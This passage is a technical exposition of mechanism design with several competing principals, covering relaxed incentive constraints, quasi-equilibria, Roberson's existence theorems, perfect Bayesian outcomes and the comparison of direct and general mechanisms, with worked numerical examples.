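An agent with positive regret in Roberson's sense has a type that, when it reports, can already expect to gain from lying or disobeying. The low-cost retailer, by contrast, regretted telling the truth only in hindsight, when its rival turned out to sell 6 cases.

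For a tolerance ε, a mechanism satisfies relaxed incentive compatibility if every agent in the team has regret of at most ε. We write F<sub>j</sub><sup>ε</sup>(m<sub>-j</sub>) for the set of such mechanisms. In a relaxed equilibrium, each principal's mechanism is the best in this set, given the other principals' mechanisms. At ε = 0, a relaxed equilibrium is the principals' equilibrium defined earlier.

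### Myerson's example with a tolerance of 0.1

In Myerson's example, decision A suits type α, B suits type β, and C is safe. If a principal chooses the decision that suits the reported type with probability x, and C otherwise, an honest agent gets x. A lying agent gets zx, where z is the expected payoff from a decision that does not suit its type, so an agent's regret from reporting honestly is (z - 1)x.

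For agent 1, z - 1 is the probability x<sub>2</sub> that team 2 chooses A or B. For agent 2, it is the probability 1 - x<sub>1</sub> that team 1 chooses C. With ε = 0.1, the two constraints are

x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub> ≤ 0.1 and (1 - x<sub>1</sub>)x<sub>2</sub> ≤ 0.1.

Each principal earns 5 + x, so it raises x until its constraint binds or x reaches 1. Neither can stay at 1. If x<sub>1</sub> were 1, principal 2 would also choose 1, and principal 1 would then have to drop to 0.1. If x<sub>2</sub> were 1, principal 1 would choose 0.1, and principal 2 would then have to drop to about 0.11. Both constraints therefore bind, and adding them gives x<sub>2</sub> = 0.2, so x<sub>1</sub> = 0.5.

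| | Team 1 | Team 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the matching decision | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Agent's expected z | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Agent's payoff from honesty | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Agent's payoff from lying | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Principal's payoff | 5.5 | 5.2 |

We still have to check designs that sometimes choose a mismatched decision or treat the two reports differently. As before, let X be the summed probability of matching decisions and Y that of mismatched ones. The two types' gains from lying add up to (z - 1)(X - Y), and regret is at least half that sum. If regret is at most ε, then X - Y ≤ 2ε/(z - 1), and the principal's payoff, 5 + (X - 5Y)/2, is at most 5 + ε/(z - 1). This bound is 5.5 for principal 1 and 5.2 for principal 2, so neither can improve on the designs in the table.

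The tolerance stops the cycle of best replies because principal 1 no longer has to abandon separation all at once. When team 2 chooses A or B with probability 0.1, principal 1 can still separate fully. As that probability rises to 0.2, principal 1's best x<sub>1</sub> falls gradually from 1 to 0.5. With exact constraints, it would drop to zero as soon as x<sub>2</sub> became positive.

The two-action example from Forges and colleagues leads to the same pair of inequalities, although the agents here disobey instead of lying. If the principals recommend entering with probabilities e<sub>1</sub> and e<sub>2</sub>, agent 1's regret is e<sub>1</sub>e<sub>2</sub> and agent 2's is (1 - e<sub>1</sub>)e<sub>2</sub>. With a tolerance of 0.1, the relaxed equilibrium is again e<sub>1</sub> = 0.5 and e<sub>2</sub> = 0.2.

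### Letting the tolerance go to zero

For any ε below 1/2, the same calculation gives x<sub>1</sub> = 1/2 and x<sub>2</sub> = 2ε. As ε falls to zero, team 1 still separates half the time, while team 2's probability of choosing C rises to 1. At this limit, neither agent can gain by lying.

The limit is a quasi-equilibrium. When ε is positive, z is above 1 for both agents, so each principal could earn at most 5 with an exactly incentive-compatible design. The principals' payoffs approach 5.5 and 5, so neither could gain by switching to such a design in the limit.

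However, it is not a principals' equilibrium, because once team 2 always chooses C, principal 1 can separate fully and earn 6. Principal 1 could not do this earlier in the sequence, because full separation gave agent 1 a regret of 2ε at every step, where the tolerance was ε.

The profile in which both teams always choose C is also a quasi-equilibrium, but it is not a relaxed equilibrium at any tolerance, because principal 1 could separate with no regret. Relaxed equilibria therefore select only the member of the family of quasi-equilibria described earlier in which principal 1 earns 5.5.

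The prediction of 5.5 is believable only if agent 1 is honest, yet both types of agent 1 know that they could gain 0.1 by lying. If they did, team 1 would choose a mismatched decision half the time, and principal 1 would earn 2.5. A smaller tolerance makes lying less tempting, but principal 1 would still drop to about 2.5 if the agent lied. So something outside the model must keep the agents honest, such as a dislike of lying or the difficulty of working out which lie is profitable. A quasi-equilibrium doesn't require such an assumption about the agents, but in it principal 1 passes up a gain of its own.

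### A small average can hide a large temptation

Regret is an average over an agent's types, so it can be small even when one type has a strong reason to lie. Suppose a type with probability 1% could gain 1 by lying and no other type could gain anything. The agent's regret is 0.01, so the mechanism meets a tolerance of ε = 0.01, although the rare type's gain is a hundred times that tolerance.

If that type lied, its own team's outcome would change only 1% of the time. But other teams' mechanisms may depend on what this team does. In Myerson's example, changing the probability that team 2 chooses A or B by 0.01 changes agent 1's regret under full separation by 0.01, which is as large as the tolerance.

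The averaging also lets a principal divide the tolerance unevenly between types. In the relaxed equilibrium above, team 1 could choose A with probability 6/11 after the report "α" and B with probability 5/11 after "β", and choose C otherwise. Type α would then gain nothing by lying and type β would gain 0.2. The average gain is still 0.1, principal 1 still earns 5.5, and team 1 still chooses C half the time, so nothing changes for team 2. But an agent that would lie for a gain of 0.15 and not for 0.1 would be honest under the even division, whereas under this one it would lie whenever its type was β.

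Myerson's proof that quasi-equilibria exist gives each type its own tolerance, whereas in Roberson's version all of an agent's types share one. Both weight a type's gain by the type's probability, so Myerson's version does not exclude a large gain for the 1% type either. A stricter condition would cap what an agent could gain once it knew its type, without weighting by probability. A cap of 0.1 would exclude the uneven design but keep the equilibrium in the table, in which every type gains exactly 0.1.

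With finitely many types, the choice between these tolerances matters less as ε falls, because a type with probability p can gain at most ε/p. But with a continuum of types, the constraint allows a large gain to a small enough group of types, however small ε is.

### When a relaxed equilibrium exists

Roberson proves that a relaxed equilibrium exists for every positive ε under the following assumptions:

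- **Compact spaces.** The types, the principals' decisions and the agents' actions may be infinite in number, but each set is bounded and contains its own limits. Payments, for example, need a ceiling.
- **Continuous payoffs.** A small change in types or decisions changes everyone's payoff only slightly. This excludes a contest in which the team with the highest output takes the whole prize, because a tiny change near a tie would move all of it.
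- **Well-behaved type densities.** Types may be correlated within and across teams, but their joint distribution must have a bounded, continuous density relative to independent draws. Inside a team, this density must also stay above some positive number.
- **A baseline decision.** Each team has a fallback of the kind described earlier, which none of its agents would ever want to disobey.

With finitely many types, the density assumption means full support within each team. It therefore excludes the two salespeople who have seen the same order book, but allows two retailers in different teams whose costs always match. If those costs could take any value in a range, the retailers would also violate the assumption, because independent draws would match with probability zero.

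The baseline decision gives each principal a mechanism with no regret. The principal can mix it with any mechanism m<sub>j</sub> whose regret is at most ε, using the baseline with probability λ and m<sub>j</sub> otherwise, without telling the agents which. An agent's gain from any deviation is then a weighted average of its gains under the two mechanisms, and its gain under the baseline is never positive. Regret under the mixture is therefore at most (1 - λ)ε, which leaves a slack of at least λε.

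Because of this slack, the mixture stays within the tolerance when the rivals' mechanisms change slightly. In Myerson's example with ε = 0.1, full separation just meets the tolerance when team 2 chooses A or B with probability 0.1. If that probability rises to 0.101, agent 1's regret also rises to 0.101, which exceeds the tolerance. But principal 1 can ignore the report one time in a hundred and choose C. Regret then falls to 0.99 × 0.101, just under 0.1, and principal 1 earns 5.99 instead of 6. By putting less weight on the baseline, a principal can get as close to m<sub>j</sub> as it likes, provided the change in the rivals' mechanisms is small enough. This property, lower hemicontinuity, fails under exact constraints.

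At ε = 0, the slack λε is zero no matter how much weight the principal puts on the baseline. Even if principal 1 chose C 99% of the time and separated otherwise, agent 1 would still gain a little by lying whenever x<sub>2</sub> was positive.

### From slack to a fixed point

The slack argument works only if a small change in the rivals' mechanisms has a small effect on regret, which needs proof because there are infinitely many possible lies and action plans. Roberson treats two mechanisms as close if they produce similar joint distributions of types and decisions when agents are honest. Since payoffs are continuous, a small change in the rivals' mechanisms then shifts the payoff from every deviation by at most the same small bound, so the payoff from the best deviation also shifts by at most that bound.

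A small change in the team's own mechanism can have a large effect. Suppose a manager recommends exactly 10 hours of work if a colleague is one type, and 10 hours and one second if the colleague is the other. The worker can infer the colleague's type from the extra second and may gain by disobeying. If the manager shortens the extra time towards zero, the worker can still infer the type until the two recommendations coincide, so the worker's regret can drop suddenly at the limit. Such drops don't invalidate the proof, because a limit of mechanisms with regret of at most ε still has regret of at most ε. Roberson proves this by examining each agent's problem separately, a method from the single-principal theory in *Existence of Optimal Mechanisms in Principal-Agent Problems*.

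The rest of the argument follows the proof of Debreu's theorem for finite problems. The relaxed sets are non-empty, convex and compact, and they change continuously with the rivals' mechanisms. By Berge's maximum theorem, the set of a principal's best replies is then non-empty and compact, and if the rivals' mechanisms converge, any limit of best replies to them is a best reply to their limit. The set is also convex, because the principal's payoff is linear in its own mechanism. The Fan–Glicksberg theorem, which extends Kakutani's theorem to infinite-dimensional spaces, then gives a profile in which every mechanism is a best reply to the others.

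For finite problems, Myerson had already used equilibria with relaxed constraints as a step towards quasi-equilibrium, without assuming a baseline decision or full support. Roberson extends the analysis to infinite spaces, which most applied models need because their costs, outputs and payments vary continuously. Quasi-equilibria exist there too, because Myerson's step of letting ε go to zero still works. Martimort and Stole likewise guarantee existence by using quasi-equilibria when two principals share an agent.

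### How much the baseline assumption excludes

If agents take no private actions, the baseline assumption holds automatically, because a principal can make the same decision after every report and its agents have no instructions to disobey. It also holds in many models of hidden effort, because an agent that is paid nothing whatever happens usually does best by choosing the easiest effort level, regardless of its type or its rivals. In the two-action example, staying out serves as the baseline because it is never worse for either agent than entering.

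The assumption can fail even in teams whose incentives are easy to satisfy. In the earlier example of lying and disobeying together, type α gets 2 from action a and 0 from b, and type β gets the reverse. The baseline has to recommend the same action to both types, so one of them will disobey unless the principal has a decision, such as cancelling the project, that makes the action irrelevant. But the principal could recommend a to type α and b to type β without any extra payment, and neither type would have a reason to lie or disobey.

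It can also fail when the best action depends on what a rival does. For example, a retailer that wants to advertise in whichever of two districts its competitor neglects has no action that is best whatever the competitor does.

The slack argument does not need such a strong assumption. It requires only that some mechanism be exactly incentive compatible against each profile of the rivals' mechanisms, and this mechanism can differ between profiles. With finitely many types and actions, such a mechanism always exists, as Forges and colleagues note, because the agents' game has an equilibrium. With infinitely many, the existence of an equilibrium has to be proved unless there is a baseline decision. Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber proved in 1985 that many Bayesian games with infinitely many types have equilibria, so a weaker assumption may be enough.

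### A contest with an exact equilibrium

Roberson's other theorem needs no tolerance, but it applies to a much narrower setting. Several teams compete for shares of a fixed prize, and each team has one member who privately knows their production cost. The principal assigns the member an output and pays them a fraction of the team's winnings. The member takes no hidden action and can refuse to take part after learning their type.

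For a numerical version, suppose there are two teams and a prize of $9. A member of type t, between 0 and 1, has a cost of $(2 - t) per unit, so higher types are more efficient. Types are independent across teams. Each team can produce up to 3 units, and team 1's share of the prize is

(y<sub>1</sub> + 1)/(y<sub>1</sub> + y<sub>2</sub> + 2),

where y<sub>1</sub> and y<sub>2</sub> are the teams' outputs. This is a smoothed form of the Tullock contest, in which shares are proportional to output. Adding 1 to each output prevents the shares from jumping when both teams produce almost nothing.

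The problem would be trivial if members had no right to refuse. Each principal would demand 3 units and pay nothing. The member would have no reason to lie, because their report would make no difference, and the principal could not do better whatever the other team did.

### Why money and a fixed order of types help

An extra unit of output always costs a more efficient member less. So if one type would accept a larger output in return for a larger reward, every more efficient type would too. Economists call this property single crossing. It implies that honest reporting is possible only if the assigned output q(t) never falls as efficiency rises. To see this, take two types t″ > t′ and add their honesty constraints. The rewards cancel, which leaves

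[c(t′) - c(t″)] × [q(t″) - q(t′)] ≥ 0,

where c(t) is the cost per unit. The first bracket is positive, so the second cannot be negative.

The output rule then determines the average rewards, apart from a constant. A member slightly more efficient than type s could claim to be type s, produce q(s) at a slightly lower cost and keep the saving. To prevent this, the member's payoff u(t) has to rise with efficiency at the rate -c′(s)q(s), where c′ is the slope of the cost function. This gives the envelope formula:

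u(t) = u(0) + ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>t</sup> [-c′(s)] q(s) ds.

The average reward is u(t) plus the production cost c(t)q(t). The principal sets u(0) to zero because the least efficient type will still take part and any higher value would only cost money.

In the numerical version, suppose types below 1/2 produce 1 unit and the rest produce 2. The formula gives average rewards of $2 for 1 unit and $3.50 for 2 units. A member of type 1/2 has a cost of $1.50 per unit and earns $0.50 either way. More efficient members prefer to produce 2 units, and less efficient ones prefer 1.

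This calculation does not involve team 2, whose mechanism affects how much team 1 wins but not which output rules allow honesty or what average rewards those rules require. In Myerson's example, however, the other team affects how strongly each type prefers one decision to another. Type α gains z - 1 by getting B instead of A, and type β gains 1 - z. When z is 1, neither type prefers B to A, and the principal can separate them. When z is above 1, type α has the stronger preference for B, although B is the decision that suits type β. As before, no payment can correct this if both types value money equally.

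In the large-order example, the supplier's set of usable designs shrank abruptly when q, the probability of an aggressive rival, rose above 1/2, but only because the supplier could not pay its agent. At q = 0.51, a large order is worth 0.96 to a high type and -1 to a low type, while a small order is worth 1 to both. If payoffs are in dollars, a $0.04 bonus with each large order would keep both types honest, and the supplier could still send large orders to high types only.

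### Slack in the budget

The principal in the contest cannot pay out more than the team has won. Suppose team 1 always produces 3 units. The least efficient type has a cost of $6, so the average reward must be $6. If team 2 is equally likely to produce 0 or 2 units, team 1 wins either $7.20 or $5.14, and $5.14 is too little to cover a fixed payment of $6. But the winnings average $6.17, so the principal can instead promise 35/36 of whatever the team wins. The member then gets either $7 or $5, which averages $6.

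A proportional share of this kind works whenever the required average reward lies between zero and the team's expected winnings. Because types are independent across teams, the member's true type does not change what they expect the rival to produce, so every type that makes a given report expects the same amount from the share.

A principal's rivals can therefore shrink its set of usable designs only by making some of them unaffordable. If team 2 always produces 1 unit, team 1 wins exactly $6 with an output of 3, just enough to pay the reward. If team 2 raises its output to 1.1, team 1 wins only $5.90 and can no longer use that design. But it can use a nearby one. If team 1 cuts its output to 2.9, the average reward falls to $5.80, which its winnings of $5.85 cover.

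To guarantee that a nearby design always exists, Roberson assumes that the principal can profitably assign the same positive output, called a pooling output, to every type, even when all the rivals produce as much as they can. An output of 1 works in the example. If team 2 produces 3 units, team 1 wins $3, and a reward of only $2 covers the least efficient type's cost. The design therefore has a budget slack of at least $1 whatever team 2 does.

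The pooling design serves the same purpose here as the baseline in the relaxed problem. A principal can move any affordable design slightly towards it by taking a weighted average of the two output rules, with a small weight ρ on the pooling design. Rewards change in proportion, and expected winnings are at least the weighted average of the winnings under the two designs, because the theorem assumes that a team's share rises with its own output at a diminishing rate. The new design has a slack of at least ρ × $1, so it remains affordable after a small change by the rivals. The set of exactly incentive-compatible, affordable designs is therefore lower hemicontinuous, even though honesty need not be strictly better than lying for any type.

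Diminishing returns also make lotteries over outputs unnecessary. If a principal replaces a lottery with its average output and keeps the average reward the same, the member's expected cost and incentives do not change, and the team's expected winnings rise or stay the same. In Myerson's trading example and the supplier's linear programme, by contrast, the best mechanism needed a lottery.

Roberson can therefore look for an equilibrium among rules under which output never falls as efficiency rises. These rules form a compact, convex set, and the same fixed-point theorem gives an equilibrium. In this equilibrium, the agents' constraints hold exactly, and no principal can gain by switching to any other mechanism that satisfies them, including one that uses lotteries.

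The result does not contradict Myerson's example, because it excludes the kind of interaction that prevents equilibrium there. Members of different teams affect one another only through the money their teams win, not by changing one another's costs or preferences between decisions.

### Why several members block the proof

When a team has two or more members, the envelope formula determines an average reward for each type of each member, and the principal has to pay all of these rewards out of the same winnings. It is not enough for the team's average winnings to match the average total it owes.

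Suppose a team with two members always wins $4. Each member is efficient with probability one half, independently of the other, and needs an average reward of $3.50 when efficient and $0.50 when inefficient. The principal cannot deliver these rewards, even though their average total is $4, exactly what the team wins, and no member needs more than $4. At least one member is efficient only three quarters of the time, so averaged over all cases, at most $3 can go to efficient members, but they need $3.50 in total.

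To extend the theorem, someone would have to describe the set of all combinations of average rewards that a team can deliver, and show that it changes continuously with the rivals' mechanisms. Roberson leaves this open.

The theorem on relaxed equilibria applies to contests with several members, but it does not let members refuse to participate, so the principals would again demand the maximum output for no pay. Roberson notes that adding voluntary participation to the general model would need further assumptions, such as the existence of an incentive-compatible mechanism that leaves every type better off than refusing by at least some fixed margin, whatever the rivals do.

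## The whole game: which equilibrium the agents play after a deviation

A principals' equilibrium compares each mechanism with the best design in F<sub>j</sub>(m<sub>-j</sub>). This comparison assumes that when a principal offers a new mechanism, its agents will be truthful and obedient as long as doing so is an equilibrium. But a mechanism can have several equilibria, and the principal does not choose which one the agents play. In Myerson's example, full separation gives principal 1 a payoff of 6 if agent 1 is honest and 0 if it lies. When team 2 always chooses C, agent 1 is indifferent between honesty and lying.

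### A game that begins with the mechanisms

Forges and colleagues model one large game in which the principals move first. Each principal secretly offers its team a general mechanism, with any finite number of reports and messages. An agent's strategy specifies what it would report and how it would act under every mechanism its principal could offer, including those it does not expect. Agents may randomise, but each principal picks a single mechanism.

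With only one team, we could require the agents to play an equilibrium after every offer. With two teams, an agent that sees an unexpected offer still does not know what the rival principal has offered, so we must also specify what it believes about that offer. Forges and colleagues apply the belief rule described earlier, under which the agent keeps its expectations about the other teams. Without this rule, agents could justify a lie that hurt their own principal by supposing that a rival had changed its mechanism.

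The rule also keeps the rivals' behaviour fixed in the modified payoffs v<sub>i</sub>. After a deviation, the team's agents are therefore in an ordinary game among themselves, and the equilibrium they play in it is the continuation equilibrium. A profile of outcomes m is a perfect Bayesian outcome of the whole game if two conditions hold for every team j:

- Principal j has a mechanism with a perfect Bayesian continuation equilibrium whose outcome is m<sub>j</sub>.
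- Every mechanism that principal j could offer has at least one perfect Bayesian continuation equilibrium in which principal j gets no more than it gets in m.

The second condition allows the agents to respond to a deviation in the way their principal likes least, as long as that response is an equilibrium among them.

### One discouraging response or none that encourages

Forges and colleagues show that a principals' equilibrium is harder to satisfy than what they call a robust equilibrium. In a robust equilibrium, the mechanisms are incentive compatible given each other, and no principal could do better by switching to another mechanism, direct or general, whichever Nash equilibrium its agents then play.

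The two concepts are equivalent. By the revelation principle, F<sub>j</sub>(m<sub>-j</sub>) is the set of outcomes of all those Nash equilibria, so m<sub>j</sub> is the best design in that set exactly when no outcome in it is better for principal j than m<sub>j</sub>. Both concepts require a deviation to be unprofitable even if the agents respond as the principal would like best, whereas a perfect Bayesian outcome requires only that some credible response make the deviation unprofitable.

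Economists who study principals competing for agents use a similar concept, strongly robust equilibrium, which Larry Epstein and Michael Peters introduced in 1999. In their setting, principals post their mechanisms publicly. *Strongly robust equilibrium and competing-mechanism games* (Han, 2007) considers agents without private information whose efforts the principals can write into contracts. It shows that a strongly robust equilibrium in which each principal chooses a simple contract, without randomizing, survives when principals can deviate to mechanisms of any complexity, however the agents respond. *Robust Equilibria in General Competing Mechanism Games* (Han, 2021) extends the analysis to agents with private information.

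Forges and colleagues use an example with one principal and one agent to show how a principals' equilibrium differs from a perfect Bayesian outcome. The agent is indifferent between actions a and b, and the principal prefers a. Suppose the principal gets 1 from a and 0 from b. In the only principals' equilibrium, the agent plays a for certain. But every outcome is a perfect Bayesian outcome. For example, if the agent plays a with probability 0.3 whatever mechanism it sees, it has no reason to change because it is indifferent, and the principal cannot get more than 0.3.

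The supplier in the large-order example faces the same difficulty at q = 1/2, where a high-type agent is indifferent between a large order and a small one. If the supplier sends large orders only to agents who report a high type, it earns 6 when agents are honest, but 2 when high types claim to be low, because everyone then gets a small order. It can secure 5 by sending everyone a large order, so its payoff in a perfect Bayesian outcome can be anything from 5 to 6.

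A small payment may break this indifference. If payoffs are in dollars and the supplier can add a one-cent bonus to each large order, high types strictly prefer large orders and low types still strictly prefer small ones. Honesty is then the only continuation equilibrium, and the supplier earns $5.995. No equilibrium can therefore give it less than that, and as the bonus shrinks toward zero, $6 becomes the only possible equilibrium payoff.

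### Both teams always choose C

Myerson's example has no principals' equilibrium, but Attar and colleagues show that it has a perfect Bayesian equilibrium in which both principals always choose C. Each principal then earns 5, so we need to check that neither can earn more by deviating.

Suppose principal 1 deviates. Since team 2 always chooses C, z is 1 for agent 1. Both of its types get 1 from A or B and nothing from C, so they send whichever report makes C less likely. If one report does so, both types send it and principal 1 learns nothing. If C has probability c after that report, principal 1 earns

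5c + 3(1 - c),

which is at most 5. The 3 is what a principal earns from choosing A or B without knowing the type.

If C is equally likely after both reports, the agent is indifferent between them. Attar and colleagues assume that type α then sends the report more likely to lead to B, and type β the one more likely to lead to A. The summed probability Y of mismatched decisions is then at least as large as X, that of matching ones, so principal 1's payoff, 5 + (X - 5Y)/2, is again at most 5. Under full separation, type α claims to be β and gets B, while type β claims to be α and gets A, so the deviation yields 0 instead of 6.

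Agent 1 does not have to be this hostile to deter principal 1. If it sent the same report whatever its type, full separation would yield 3. Both types have the same preferences, so in any mechanism, including one with extra reports, some report is best for both. If both types send that report, principal 1 can earn at most 5.

Principal 2 cannot gain by deviating, no matter how its agent responds. When team 1 always chooses C, z is 2 for agent 2, and every incentive-compatible design has X ≤ Y. The outcome of any continuation equilibrium is such a design, so principal 2 earns at most 5.

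Attar and colleagues study a version in which agents see both principals' mechanisms and principals can ask only for types. Forges and colleagues observe that the same outcome still holds when mechanisms are private. Even if agent 2 saw principal 1 deviate, it could do nothing in response, because principal 2 chooses C after every report.

Attar and colleagues take this result to show that Myerson's non-existence problem comes from the assumption that each principal gets its preferred continuation equilibrium. The example also has no strongly robust equilibrium, because that concept relies on the same assumption.

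The whole game also has an equilibrium in which team 1 separates fully and team 2 always chooses C. Both agents now have z = 1 and are indifferent about what to report under full separation. Agent 1 reports honestly, which gives principal 1 a payoff of 6. Agent 2 would send the same report for both types if principal 2 tried to separate them, so principal 2 stays at 5. The definition allows the agents to behave differently without giving a reason why they would.

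### Does a perfect Bayesian outcome always exist?

Forges and colleagues know of no existence theorem that covers the whole game. They prove that an equilibrium exists in one case, where principals make no enforceable decisions and can only pass messages. Agents can then send the same report whatever their types and ignore every message they receive. If all agents do this, they play a finite Bayesian game without communication, which always has an equilibrium, and no principal can change the outcome by offering a different mechanism.

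This covers the two-action example, which has no principals' equilibrium. Both agents can stay out whatever their principals recommend. Agent 1 could also enter with any fixed probability, because it loses nothing by entering when agent 2 stays out.

Forges and colleagues also leave open whether every quasi-equilibrium is a perfect Bayesian outcome. If it is, every finite problem has a perfect Bayesian outcome, because Myerson proved that every finite problem has a quasi-equilibrium. The set of quasi-equilibria and the set of perfect Bayesian outcomes are identical in both the two-action example and Myerson's. In the two-action example, they consist of the profiles in which agent 2 stays out. In Myerson's, they consist of the profiles in which team 2 always chooses C and principal 1 earns between 5 and 6.

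A limiting argument that is not in their article appears to give a positive answer whenever each team has either full support or no private actions. Take a quasi-equilibrium m, the sequence of nearby profiles that supports it, and any mechanism γ to which principal j might deviate:

1. Against the rivals' mechanisms at each step of the sequence, the agents' game under γ has a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, because it is a finite game.
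2. By the revelation principle, the outcome is incentive compatible against those mechanisms. It therefore gives principal j no more than its best payoff at that step. By the definition of a quasi-equilibrium, any excess of this best payoff over principal j's payoff in m shrinks to zero.
3. Some subsequence of these equilibria converges. Its limit is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium under γ against m<sub>-j</sub> itself, because payoffs and beliefs given by Bayes' rule vary continuously. Principal j gets no more in this equilibrium than in m.

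The agents therefore have a credible response that deters every deviation. In Myerson's example, agent 1 strictly prefers to lie under full separation when team 2 chooses A with probability 1/t. In the limit, agent 1 is indifferent, so lying is still a best reply. We can now defend quasi-equilibrium by assuming only that agent 1 lies when indifferent, rather than that it suspects team 2 might choose A.

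The argument also applies when the lower value of z in Myerson's example is 0.75. Always choosing C is then not a perfect Bayesian outcome, because agent 1 would strictly prefer to be honest if principal 1 separated fully. But the quasi-equilibrium described earlier for this case, in which each team sometimes separates, is a perfect Bayesian outcome. In it, both agents are indifferent and each principal earns more than 5. If either principal deviated, its agent could send the same report for both types, and the principal would then earn at most 5.

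The restriction to full support or no private actions is necessary. In the earlier example of a threat that no agent would carry out, the principal earns 1 from its best incentive-compatible mechanism but at most 2/3 if agents are sequentially rational. With a single principal, the best incentive-compatible mechanism is a quasi-equilibrium, so the example has a quasi-equilibrium that is not a perfect Bayesian outcome.

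### Direct and general mechanisms

Applied models usually let principals offer only direct mechanisms. We can compare the whole game, in which principals may offer general mechanisms, with a direct game that has the same order of play but allows only direct ones. Forges and colleagues prove three inclusions, each under a condition that every team must meet:

| Inclusion | Condition on every team |
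|---|---|
| Every principals' equilibrium is a perfect Bayesian outcome of the general game | Full support or no private actions |
| Every perfect Bayesian outcome of the general game is one of the direct game | Full support or no private actions |
| Every perfect Bayesian outcome of the direct game is one of the general game | A single agent or no enforceable decision |

In a principals' equilibrium, no principal gains by deviating, whichever continuation equilibrium the agents then play. The condition on the team ensures that truth and obedience form an equilibrium among the agents when no principal deviates. A principals' equilibrium therefore gives an equilibrium of the whole game. But an equilibrium of the whole game need not be a principals' equilibrium, as we saw with the agent who was indifferent between a and b.

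We move from the general game to the direct one by replacing each equilibrium mechanism with the direct mechanism that simulates it. A principal restricted to direct mechanisms has fewer deviations, so if no deviation is profitable in the general game, none is profitable in the direct game.

For the same reason, the direct game might have extra outcomes that a principal could undo by offering a more elaborate mechanism. To rule this out, Forges and colleagues look for a direct substitute for each general mechanism, one whose equilibrium outcomes are all equilibrium outcomes of the original. If the agents can deter the principal from offering the substitute by playing some equilibrium, then the original mechanism has an equilibrium with the same outcome, which deters the principal from offering the original too.

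With a single agent, the substitute simulates a best strategy for the agent in the original mechanism. As in the earlier simulation argument, anything the agent can achieve in the substitute is also achievable in the original. The agent's highest payoff is therefore the same in both, so every optimal strategy in the substitute has an optimal counterpart in the original.

If the principal makes no enforceable decision, the substitute always sends the same messages. Its equilibria are those the agents could play without communicating. These equilibria remain available in any mechanism, because the agents can make their reports uninformative and ignore the messages they receive.

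Full equality between the two games therefore holds if each team either has a single agent or has full support and no enforceable decision. Myerson's example meets this condition, as does the retail example with a finite list of possible contracts. A manufacturer with one retailer cannot avoid an unwelcome equilibrium by asking the retailer to report information beyond its costs.

The case without enforceable decisions relies on all the information coming from the agents. *What it is to Obey* (Whitmeyer 2026) studies a designer who can reveal facts that the agents don't know. Without such facts, a designer who expects the worst equilibrium can still just recommend actions, because the agents could ignore any other messages too. When the designer has such facts to reveal, ignoring its messages may no longer be a best reply. In one of the paper's games, each of two agents has a target action,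 and a hidden role determines whether an agent cares what the other does. If the designer only recommends the targets, there is a bad equilibrium in which neither agent chooses its target. If the designer also reveals the roles, one agent strictly prefers its target whatever the other does, the other agent then chooses its target too, and the bad equilibrium disappears.

### Several agents and an enforceable decision

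When a team has several agents and an enforceable decision, neither substitute is generally available. The direct mechanism that simulates a general one can have bad equilibria that the general one lacks. If the agents would play one of these after a deviation, the principal would not profit from deviating to the direct mechanism, but might profit from deviating to the general one. Forges and colleagues conjectured, without a counterexample, that equality fails for such teams even with only one principal.

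Whitmeyer's example of two agents who may lie together gives a counterexample to the conjecture, which his article does not discuss. Types are independent and equally likely, so the team has full support, and the principal's decision is enforceable. Suppose the principal gets 2 if both agents tell the truth, 1 if both lie, 0.5 if only one lies, and 1 if the decision involves the extra message C. With C available, truth-telling is the only equilibrium and the principal gets 2.

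Every direct mechanism that can give the principal a payoff of 2 is the original one with its reports relabelled, so it also has the equilibrium worth 1. Whitmeyer proves that direct mechanisms with an equilibrium worth almost 2 also have one worth almost 1. So there is a single v below 2 such that every direct mechanism has an equilibrium worth at most v.

In the direct game, the agents can keep the principal's payoff at v. The principal offers an incentive-compatible mechanism worth v, and the agents respond to any other direct mechanism with an equilibrium worth no more than v. A mechanism worth exactly v exists because the principal can mix designs worth more than v with designs worth less. In the general game, the principal would offer the mechanism with C and get 2. The outcome worth v is therefore a perfect Bayesian outcome of the direct game but not of the general one.

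### Which notion suits applications

Attar and colleagues favour perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Economists use games between manufacturers and retailers to predict contracts, which they can't do if the game has no equilibrium. Attar and colleagues also point out that principals don't fully control how their agents coordinate after a deviation. In Whitmeyer's example, lying together is a strict equilibrium, so either agent would lose by being the only one to tell the truth. A principal that counted on honesty there would be assuming that both agents stopped lying at the same time.

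The main drawback of using perfect Bayesian equilibrium is that it can allow many outcomes. Some of them depend on indifferent agents who help their principal in equilibrium but hurt it after a deviation. A principals' equilibrium does not depend on any such response, because no response makes a deviation profitable. Roberson therefore keeps Myerson's concept and relaxes the agents' constraints. Myerson's concept also lets an analyst find a best reply with a linear programme over F<sub>j</sub>(m<sub>-j</sub>). In the whole game, the analyst must find a response that deters each possible mechanism.

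Payments can make the choice between the concepts matter less. Whitmeyer shows how a principal can make honest reporting the only equilibrium by adjusting each agent's payment based on the other agents' reports. The adjustments average zero as long as the others are honest, so they don't affect an honest agent's incentives. If the frequencies of the others' reports differ from those honesty would produce, large enough adjustments give some agent sufficient reason to change its report, so no dishonest equilibrium survives.

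If a principal can make such payments whatever its rivals do, it can guarantee itself almost its best payoff in F<sub>j</sub>(m<sub>-j</sub>), so it would reject any outcome that gave it noticeably less. If every principal can do this, each perfect Bayesian outcome is also a principals' equilibrium, and agents can no longer deter deviations by coordinating on a bad response.

Besides the conditions on types and payoffs given earlier, this requires that payments have no limit and that any two types of an agent differ in how they compare some decisions. Myerson's example fails this last requirement when team 2 always chooses C, because both types of agent 1 then have the same preferences. If they also value money equally, principal 1 cannot use payments to make both types strictly prefer honesty, so both teams can still always choose C in equilibrium.

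## Several principals who share one agent

In common agency, unlike in separate teams, one agent receives every principal's offer and then reports privately to each of them. Each principal still controls only its own decision and cannot make that decision depend directly on the others' offers. But if one principal changes its offer, the agent sees the change and may ask the other principals for something different.

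### What a report of type leaves out

Pavan and Calzolari (2010) analyse two sellers who share a buyer. A buyer of type θ who gets q<sub>1</sub> units from seller 1 and q<sub>2</sub> from seller 2 values them at θ(q<sub>1</sub> + q<sub>2</sub>) + λq<sub>1</sub>q<sub>2</sub>, where λ is positive if the products are complements and negative if they are substitutes. One more unit from seller 1 is therefore worth θ + λq<sub>2</sub> to the buyer.

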